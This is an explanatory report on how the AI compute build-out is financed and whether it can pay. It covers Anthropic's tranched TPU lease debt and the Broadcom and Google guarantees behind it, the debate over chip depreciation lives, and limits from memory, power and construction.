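Frontier developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers and a shorter credit history. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how investors came to lend almost that much for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

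The largest part is $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money from investors. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group, with Blackstone and several global banks.
3. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
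4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral.

The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment available to secure it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The debt has three parts, known as tranches, with different claims on the money.

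| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of TPUs for Google, earns money when Anthropic uses more of them. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and anything left goes to the B investors. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 investors are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

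Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the entire $34.5 billion outstanding. Leaving out interest and the costs of the sale, the losses would fall like this:

| Price the racks fetch | Loss to B investors | Broadcom pays | Loss to A1 and A2 investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | none | nothing | none |
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing | none |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | none |
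| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The B investors take losses first and Broadcom second. The A investors almost never lose money unless Broadcom itself can't pay. These are worst cases because the debt builds up in stages and Anthropic's payments then reduce it.

Anthropic's financing costs less as a result. The B investors want 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 investors. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the A2 investors are repaid first and would accept a lower rate anyway.

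The backstop would be less reliable if Anthropic ran into trouble as part of a general slump. Used TPUs would then sell for little, and Broadcom's own AI revenue would fall just when it had to pay out. Broadcom has other businesses to draw on, but it and its partners describe this deal as the first in a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for frontier developers through 2028. If Broadcom supported all of that on similar terms, its maximum exposure could reach several hundred billion dollars.

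### Five data centres with Google's support

Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud, will rent five sites to house the TPUs and provide the computing capacity to Anthropic. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the sites, and Google has guaranteed part of the rent.

| Site | Sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
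| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| **Total** | | **1,428 MW** | **$15.18 billion** | **$10.6 million** |

In Epoch AI's general cost model, construction costs about $12 million per megawatt, so lenders are paying for most of it, and perhaps all of it at the last two sites.

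At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has committed to pay for finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is delivered, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

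Lenders still charge 7.75% at Lake Mariner, more than the A2 investors get on the TPUs. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The support also has conditions and limits.

If Anthropic failed, it would stop paying for both the chips and the space, so Broadcom and Google might have to pay out at the same time. Google could make better use of the space than most landlords, because it could run its own TPUs in buildings designed for them.

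### Do suppliers create their own demand?

Critics call some of these arrangements circular, because a supplier helps to pay for purchases of its own products. The usual example is the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Under it, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt of IT power requires about $21 billion of chips and networking at the prices used earlier for a one-gigawatt site, so Nvidia could have funded nearly half of its sales under the deal. The letter did not bind Nvidia to invest the full sum.

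Part of the objection to suppliers financing their customers is that outsiders can learn less from the sales figures. Revenue is normally evidence that customers value a product enough to spend their own money on it, but it is weaker evidence if the money came from the supplier. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed.

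Investments can also inflate reported profits. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which rents a lot of computing capacity from Amazon. Some of the growth that made Anthropic more valuable relied on that capacity. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from its stake, equal to almost half of its net income for the quarter.

Defenders reply that vendor finance is ordinary business. Car makers lend to car buyers, and that doesn't make the demand for cars fake. Demand is real if end users eventually pay, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. That is far more than its lenders could have counted on when they made many of these commitments.

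The TPU deal is also less circular than the Nvidia letter, because outside investors supply the money and Broadcom pays only after a default. Investors put $4.5 billion into the B tranche without any support from Broadcom, after judging for themselves whether Anthropic would pay. But that tranche is only 13% of the debt, and Broadcom guarantees the other 87%. The deal is therefore stronger evidence that lenders trust Broadcom than that they trust Anthropic.

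Circular deals do the most harm in a downturn, when a supplier that has guaranteed its customers' debts loses sales and has to pay their lenders in the same year. The size of these guarantees is therefore worth watching even while every customer is paying.

### The risk to lenders

When a company builds with its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss if the spending doesn't pay off. With the switch to debt, that loss can also spread to banks, insurers and pension funds.

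In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because the boom hadn't been financed by debt. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to credit markets, so a fall in asset prices could lead to losses on loans. New debt now equals about a third of hyperscaler capex, which supports the Bank's concern and weakens Gourinchas's argument.

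The risk to lenders depends on the borrower. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have very profitable businesses that would survive the loss of their AI investments, and their lenders have claims on those businesses. According to CNA, Microsoft's debt was the cheapest to insure against default among the largest technology companies in October, even as the cost of such insurance rose for much of the AI sector. Lenders to Oracle, specialist AI clouds and single-purpose vehicles have much less to fall back on if the borrowers' AI investments fail.

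Many of these loans also depend on the same two customers. OpenAI's rent supports Oracle's debt, and Anthropic's supports the TPU vehicle and the five data centres. FactSet sees the same concentration, to a lesser degree, at the other hyperscalers. A fund that lends to a developer in Texas, a chip vehicle and an AI cloud may have spread its risk less than it thinks, because all three loans would go bad if one AI company stopped paying.

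Chips offer lenders limited protection as collateral, because a lender that repossesses them after a default has to sell or rent them in the same market that caused the default. Their price then depends on how long they stay useful.

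## How long do the chips keep their value, and can the investment pay?

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it. Its useful life is an accounting estimate, the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price. These three can differ by years, but people arguing about AI spending often mix them up.

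Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed that chips can physically last a long time. They built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from the late 2010s, and ran language models on it for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, rejected the bad ones and kept 10% more than they needed. The cluster used much more energy per token than new hardware, so it made economic sense only where electricity was cheap.

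A chip's economic life depends on its rent and running costs. The H100 owner in the earlier hourly example spends about $0.24 an hour on electricity, staff, repairs and insurance. If the rent started at $2.74 an hour and fell by 24% a year, it would take almost nine years to reach $0.24.

An owner who is short of power may replace working chips much sooner. At October 2026 rents, a megawatt of fully rented H100s brings in about $16.5 million a year. If the same power ran GB200s, they would bring in $24.5 million at the B200's rent. New servers and networking cost about $26 million per megawatt, or $6.5 million a year when spread over five years with a 10% return. Replacing the H100s would therefore gain the owner about $1.5 million a year per megawatt, and the owner could also sell the old chips.

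### The lives companies use in their accounts

A company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. Over three years, the expense is $33.3 billion a year. The cash paid and the total expense are the same in both cases, and the longer schedule only postpones some of the expense. But if the company buys more chips every year, it postpones more expense each year than it records from earlier postponements, so its reported profits are higher than they would be on the three-year schedule for as long as its spending grows.

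*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compiled the useful lives from the companies' latest annual reports. None of the companies reports AI chips separately, so the figures cover servers in general.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent changes | Effect the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some | 5 to 6 in 2024; some back to 5 in 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
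| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 in 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the latest report | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the latest report | – |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 in 2023 | $20 million less expense in 2023 |

Microsoft raised the useful life it assumes for its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Oracle raised its own from four to five in 2023, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025).

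On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of some of its equipment and Meta lengthened its own, leaving the two estimates about half a year apart. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Deep Quarry. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its net income for 2025, or about $1 a share.

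Buildings last much longer than chips. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A long lease now covers a smaller part of a building's assumed life, so more of Microsoft's leases count as ordinary rent instead of capex. This accounting change, rather than a decision to build less, explains $15 billion of the fall in Microsoft's capex plan for 2026.

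### Michael Burry's charge

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. He argued that they shouldn't depreciate chips over a longer period than the product cycle of two to three years. The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings* quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He claimed that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its earnings by 27% and Meta by 21%. According to Parameter, Burry held options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

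The Economist had made a similar estimate in September 2025, calculating that three-year lives would cut the five hyperscalers' annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8% (Fortune, 2025).

If Burry is right about how long the chips last, his total is now too low, because spending has grown. FactSet's estimates imply that the hyperscalers bought about $190 billion of processors and servers in 2025 and will buy $380 billion in 2026. For those purchases alone, spreading the cost over six years instead of three would lower depreciation by about $220 billion between 2026 and 2028. Purchases in 2027 and 2028 would add to that.

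Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, denying any resemblance to accounting frauds such as Enron. The Dig notes that Burry himself compared Nvidia to Cisco. Cisco sold real equipment at a profit during the dot-com boom, until its customers stopped buying.

Owners argue that old chips still do valuable work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Mark Zuckerberg said in an October interview that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, because compute was still scarce (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Both men run companies that report higher profits if chips last longer.

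The evidence doesn't support the word "fraud". The companies publish the useful lives they assume, and several have published the effect of changing them, so an investor can recalculate the figures. Whether those lives are too long is a separate question, which can be tested against market prices.

### What second-hand prices show

Cao and colleagues collected prices from eBay listings for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the V100 had lost 99.4% of its launch price and the A100 84.2%. Given the chips' ages, these losses are weaker support for Burry than they seem. The table also compares the paper's second-hand price for an H100 with the $25,000 average that Nvidia has disclosed for its Hopper chips.

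| Chip | Price when new | Price in March 2026 | Age | Price remaining | Six-year book value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB) | $10,000 | $60 | 7 years 10 months from launch | 0.6% | 0% |
| A100 (40 GB) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 5 years 10 months from launch | 16% | 3% |
| H100 | about $25,000 | $18,500 | 2–3 years, if bought in 2023–24 | 74% | 50–67% |

In all three cases the chip sold for more than its book value would have been under a six-year depreciation schedule. A three-year schedule would have reduced the book value of an A100 bought at launch to zero in 2023.

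The paper also fits a curve to the prices:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets its shape. A β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it ages. The fitted values are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100.

The curves are less reliable than the prices. Cao and colleagues had no prices for the first three or four years, when the chips were still in large data centres, so the early part of each curve is little more than a guess. The A100's curve shows the chip keeping 92% of its value after three years. The V100's curve gives about $715 for May 2024, but Cao and colleagues bought V100s that month for $215 each.

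These are also asking prices, which may be higher than what anyone pays. They vary by version too, and the $5,800 A100 in the paper's cost comparison is apparently the model with twice the memory. The market for used AI chips is small, so a hyperscaler that tried to sell 100,000 at once would get much less for each.

### What rents show

Rents also suggest that chips stay useful for more than two or three years, as Duprey (2026) concluded in November in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*. Even the six-year-old A100's rent rose during 2026, and the five-year lease on offer in China would keep H100s in service until about nine years after the chip's release. Occupancy is harder to check because a rental index tracks only the price of rented hours, not how many hours go unrented.

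Fortune (2026) reports the opposing view of an analyst named Brightman, who thinks AI hardware loses its value in about three years. He cites a profit of $36,000 on an H100 in its second year, a 137% return. That is about $4.11 for every hour of the year. An owner could earn that much only at shortage prices, so a fall from that level wouldn't measure ageing alone.

The rise in rents in 2026 distorts the evidence in the other direction. At a starting rent of $2.74 an hour, the H100 in the hourly example and its share of the site are worth about $50,000 when new. At $2.00, they are worth about $33,000, so the higher rent raises their value by about half. Both values are based on future rents minus running costs, assuming the chip is always rented, its rent falls 24% a year and investors want a 10% return. FactSet thinks the market evidence supports five- and six-year lives, but attributes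 part of that evidence to scarcity.

The same calculation shows how the chip's value should fall over time.

| Age | Calculated value | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 years | 48% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 years | 32% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 years | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 years | 11% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 years | 6% | 0% | 0% |

A six-year life looks about right here, but equal annual charges are too small in the early years. After two years, the accounts overstate the chip's value by 19 percentage points. The hyperscalers are growing so fast that most of their chips are new, so the low early charges affect their profits more than whether the last chips run for five years or seven. Burry is probably wrong about how long the chips last, but partly right that current profits are overstated.

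A company's accounts may not show a fall in the value of its chips for some time. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that under US rules, a company writes equipment down only when the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to generate is less than the book value. He also warns that working chips don't prove the investment was good. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than its investors could have earned elsewhere.

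### The revenue a $35 billion site needs

New Carlisle, the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses, had cost about $35 billion by March 2026. At Epoch AI's average split, servers and networking would be $24 billion of that, and land, buildings and power equipment would be $11 billion. The table spreads the $11 billion over 20 years and charges a 10% return on half of the total cost, as in the hourly example. The electricity cost is for 1.1 GW at full load.

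| Yearly cost, in billions | Servers last 3 years | Servers last 5 years | Servers last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $8.00 | $4.80 | $4.00 |
| Land, buildings and power equipment | $0.55 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| 10% return | $1.75 | $1.75 | $1.75 |
| Electricity | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| **Revenue needed** | **$11.10** | **$7.90** | **$7.10** |

Epoch AI's separate cost model gives $7.8 billion a year for a site of this size, close to the five-year column.

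Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $730 billion of capex in 2026, enough for 21 such sites. To pay for that one year of spending, they would need about $232 billion a year in extra revenue if servers last three years, $165 billion if they last five and $148 billion if they last six. These figures exclude staff and repair costs, but they also include some capex that isn't for AI. Paying for the $410 billion spent in 2025 would take another $93 billion a year if servers last five years.

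End users have to pay more than this, because developers also have salaries and other costs. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If all the new capacity went to companies that spent the same share, they would need about $290 billion of revenue to cover $165 billion of compute.

### What AI companies earn now

| Company | What the figure covers | Annual rate | Basis |
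|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Stock market filing |
| Microsoft | "AI business", early 2026 | $37 billion | Company statement |
| CoreWeave | All revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $14.6 billion | Company results |
| Nebius | All revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.9 billion | Company results |

Anthropic's figure is four times its quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports from the filing. Microsoft (2026) gave its own annual rate in April and said the rate had more than doubled in a year. Adding up the column would count some revenue twice, because AI clouds rent chips to Microsoft and developers, who then sell what the chips produce.

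OpenAI is missing because it publishes no quarterly accounts, and current figures for its revenue come from unnamed sources. If its revenue matched Anthropic's, the two would together bring in about $136 billion a year.

Unofficial figures can mislead, as Anthropic's reported operating margin shows. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that press reports before the filing gave third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%. The revenue figure was almost exactly right, but the filing showed an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of −3% before any adjustments.

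### The case that the spending will pay

The best evidence that the investment can pay comes from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language report of Financial Times figures. At an annual rate, that is about $52 billion more than a year earlier. By the method above, Amazon's entire 2025 capex of $128 billion needs about $29 billion of extra revenue a year, and its $220 billion plan for 2026 needs about $50 billion. The growth already exceeds the first sum and roughly matches the second, although most of the 2026 equipment has not had time to earn anything. Staff and other costs take part of the new revenue, but part of the capex goes to warehouses and satellites.

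The developers' finances have also improved. Anthropic's compute bill fell from 172% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 57% a year later, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* (2026). Its revenue grew thirteenfold over the same period. More than 1,900 of its customers had each spent at least $1 million in the past year, so demand is broad and goes beyond experiments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Nvidia And The Next AI Trade* reports that investors agreed to buy 980 million shares in Anthropic's stock market listing at $83 each, above the range the company had proposed.

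An owner with spare chips can also rent them out while compute is scarce. SpaceX already does this, and Zuckerberg said a cloud business was "definitely on the table" at Meta. If the chips keep running after their owner has written them off, they bring in revenue with almost no cost beyond electricity and upkeep.

### The case that it won't

Owners could lose money even if demand for compute grows quickly, because high rents depend on a shortage and owners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capacity that would end it. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the stock grew that much again and total spending on compute doubled, average revenue per H100-equivalent would fall by 23%, roughly the decline assumed above. If spending rose by only 50%, revenue per H100-equivalent would fall by 42%. That would cut a rent of $2.74 an hour to $1.58,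 less than the $1.67 that the H100 owner in the hourly example needs even when every hour is rented.

Demand growth shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose about 150% in the second quarter of 2026 and 50% in the third. The third-quarter rate is still very fast, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. Another threat, in Burry's view, is that businesses could run small models on their own machines and rent less compute.

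Companies that borrow to buy chips have little room for error. CoreWeave earned $207 million of operating income in the third quarter but paid $846 million of net interest and lost $709 million, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'* (2026). Nebius, another specialist AI cloud, expects $12–13 billion of revenue in 2027 and $40–45 billion of spending. By mid-November, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost 11.45% of the debt each year, compared with 3.16% for Oracle and 1.12% for Meta, according to Gairola's *Michael Burry Shares Stark Warning About AI Boom*. Investors evidently saw a real possibility that CoreWeave would default, even though it was still growing fast.

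Much of the spending will also recur. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. At current prices, replacing the $380 billion of equipment bought this year would cost $63 billion a year if it lasts six years, or $127 billion a year if it lasts three. An AI company that stopped buying chips would fall behind its competitors within a few years, whereas a railway company could run trains on the same track for decades after it stopped building.

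The four large cloud companies' spending up to 2025 is probably paying for itself at current rents. Their current spending is riskier. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, their capital spending from 2025 to 2027 will need about $480 billion of revenue a year, and much of the demand for that capacity doesn't exist yet.

### How much compute should a developer buy?

Developers have to reserve compute before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that the bill could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. A developer that buys too little may be unable to serve its customers reliably. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's paying customers have run into outages and usage limits. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would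 double its own limits.

Suppose a developer has $60 billion of revenue and needs to spend 57% of revenue on compute. It can buy enough compute for revenue to double or triple. The table shows what it has left after paying for compute, but before paying staff and all other costs.

| Demand next year | Buys compute for $120 billion of revenue | Buys compute for $180 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
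| $60 billion | −$8 billion | −$43 billion |
| $120 billion | $52 billion | $17 billion |
| $180 billion | $52 billion, with $60 billion of sales turned away | $77 billion |

If demand triples, the cautious buyer misses out on $25 billion and loses customers to rivals, but it survives. If demand doesn't grow, the bold buyer is $43 billion short, even before paying salaries. This fits Axios's report that Amodei said he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much.

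Anthropic has since lost money because it had too little compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss to the company's short-term purchases of computing capacity. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The extra compute may still have been worth buying, because the alternative might have been to turn customers away.

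Anthropic has also made much larger long-term commitments, which totalled $900.9 billion by November 2026, including $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than the company's current annual revenue. To keep compute at 57% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $124 billion of revenue in that year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the existing commitments average $117 billion a year, which would require annual revenue of about $206 billion at the same percentage.

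Anthropic has some protection. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's commitments twice. It can also issue up to $42 billion of notes to pay the rent on one large equipment lease with Broadcom and its financing partners. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and holders can convert them into shares at a discount. The notes are a partial hedge because investors would cover some of the rent if sales disappointed, but the higher interest rate would apply when Anthropic was least able to pay it.

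A developer that has overestimated only its own sales can also sublet its spare compute. That may not work if demand for AI falls short everywhere, because all the developers will be trying to sublet at once.

### What would remain if the owners failed?

Investors in canals, railways and long-distance fibre often lost their money, but the networks served later owners for decades. Feeley uses this history to support Zuckerberg's view that compute will keep its value. The comparison fits the buildings better than the chips. At a $35 billion AI site, about $11 billion pays for land, buildings and power equipment, which a new owner could use for several generations of hardware. The other $24 billion pays for servers and networking that will be outdated within a decade.

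A bankruptcy wouldn't destroy the chips. A new owner might buy an H100 and its share of the site for $12,500, a quarter of the original cost, and expect to use it for three more years. If the chip was always rented, the new owner could cover its costs and earn a 10% return by charging about $0.79 an hour, less than half the rate the first owner needed. Start-ups and universities could then afford far more compute. Owners that had paid full price would have to compete with these lower rents, so one bankruptcy could lead to others.

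## How far can the build-out grow, and how have past forecasts done?

The leading developers have roughly quadrupled their computing power each year, and they could probably do so for another year or two. Keeping that pace until 2030 would take far more money than the world now spends on AI. Limits on chip production, power, construction or lending could slow them down well before then.

### Chips and memory

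An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) estimated how fast the supply of each could grow. He wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Wafers were plentiful in 2023, when TSMC's two most advanced production lines could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips and AI used about 2 million, or 3%. Dean calculated that even if AI's use of that capacity doubled every year, it would reach no more than about 40% by 2027.

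Packaging and memory were much tighter. Suppliers had expanded both by a factor of 2.5 in 2024 but planned to expand them only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean expected suppliers to beat those plans and double their output each year, then cut his estimate to 1.65 times a year because the manufacturing was getting harder. He also expected each unit of silicon to do 1.35 times as much computing every year, which brings the combined growth to about 2.2 times a year.

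Sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so these shortages slowed the build-out less than he expected. The shortages continue, especially in memory, where they have raised server prices. Epoch AI singled out memory, and SemiAnalysis had pointed to both packaging and memory in 2024, when it dismissed claims of tenfold growth in six months.

Wafer supply could become the bottleneck later. Dean expects chip production to grow about 1.25 times a year after 2027, down from 1.65. If chips keep improving at the same rate, the computing power sold would then grow only about 1.7 times a year.

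Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more optimistic. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he forecast that AI would need chip output equal to all of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge production by 2028, and four times that by 2030. A large TSMC factory costs about $20 billion, and AI would need dozens of them. With memory and packaging plants, the total could exceed $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner thinks the industry could manage this, but worries that TSMC won't try, because it expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year. TSMC has reason to be careful, since it would be left with the factories if demand fell short.

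### Electricity

Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on supply. He projected that the largest cluster in 2030 would need 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Pilz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They expected the leading site to need 9 GW by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They knew of no industrial facility that used several gigawatts, and they expected trouble with permits, equipment and local opposition.

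Aschenbrenner proposed natural gas as the power source. One producing region around Pennsylvania already supplied enough gas to generate almost 150 GW. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. Building the power plants would be harder and cost about $100 billion.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop developers. In the earlier example of an H100 rented for every hour of the year, electricity was 8% of the owner's cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by only 8%. An owner can therefore afford to use expensive generators to get the chips running sooner, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis. Developers can also divide a training run between several sites, so no single site needs all the power.

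The record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months, which suggests that a power shortage isn't stopping the largest projects, though it may still delay smaller ones that can't build their own supply. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach found Aschenbrenner's predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

Dean expected AI data centres in the United States to need 50 GW by the end of 2027, which he put at about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Their share of the electricity produced could be much higher, because most power plants don't run at full output all year. If the data centres drew 50 GW all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, or 10% of the electricity the country produces.

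### Construction time

Large projects take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait as its investment grows.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
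| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits slow growth most if investors want to see one generation of models earn money before they pay for the next. If each round of investment is ten times larger than the last and takes two years, investment grows by a factor of 3.2 a year. If each round takes four and a half years, the factor falls to 1.7.

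Companies can avoid some of the delay by ordering before they know the results. Alphabet, for example, has $924 billion of purchase commitments. But ordering early requires companies to forecast demand several years ahead, and they may be stuck with equipment nobody needs.

The waits can be shorter than the table suggests. SpaceXAI took about 16 months to go from clearing land for Colossus 2 to having a $36 billion site. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres typically go from empty land to operation in under two years. But construction is now holding some companies back, as Microsoft's late deliveries show.

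### Money

In November 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the investor Brad Gerstner had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion and suggested it could reach $100 billion in 2027.

By August 2026, Epoch AI had concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Its main evidence was the debt investors had provided for Anthropic's build-out. Lenders will also have a repayment record once payments on the first leases begin, which could make later deals cheaper.

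The case is weaker evidence about companies without backers like Broadcom and Google. Smaller operators pay far more to borrow, and even the largest cloud companies increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders.

AI investment is large relative to GDP, but not unprecedented. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Aschenbrenner notes that British railway investment between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of a year's GDP, an average of 4% a year. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

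### The headroom argument

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock of compute because they started with a small share of it. They can rent chips that other companies would have used, so they can keep growing faster even if chip production doesn't speed up. Epoch AI calls the share they don't yet use their headroom and estimates how quickly it could run out.

In its example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year, while the world stock triples. Their share after t years is:

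Share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. But the stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the headroom runs out sooner.

| Years from the start | Share if the stock grows 3 times a year | Share if the stock grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100%, so impossible |
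| 5 | 84% | – |

Once the headroom has gone, the developers' computing can grow only as fast as the total stock. For it to keep quadrupling every year, chip production would have to quadruple too. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, spending would have to triple annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, or 8–9% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

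Developers may have less room to grow by taking over existing compute than it appears. Other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute on long contracts, and Google and Meta need their chips for advertising and search. Developers may have to pay a lot to take it from them, as Anthropic may have done when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. They also compete with one another for it. The five leading American developers already used between a third and a half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so their combined share could at most double or triple.

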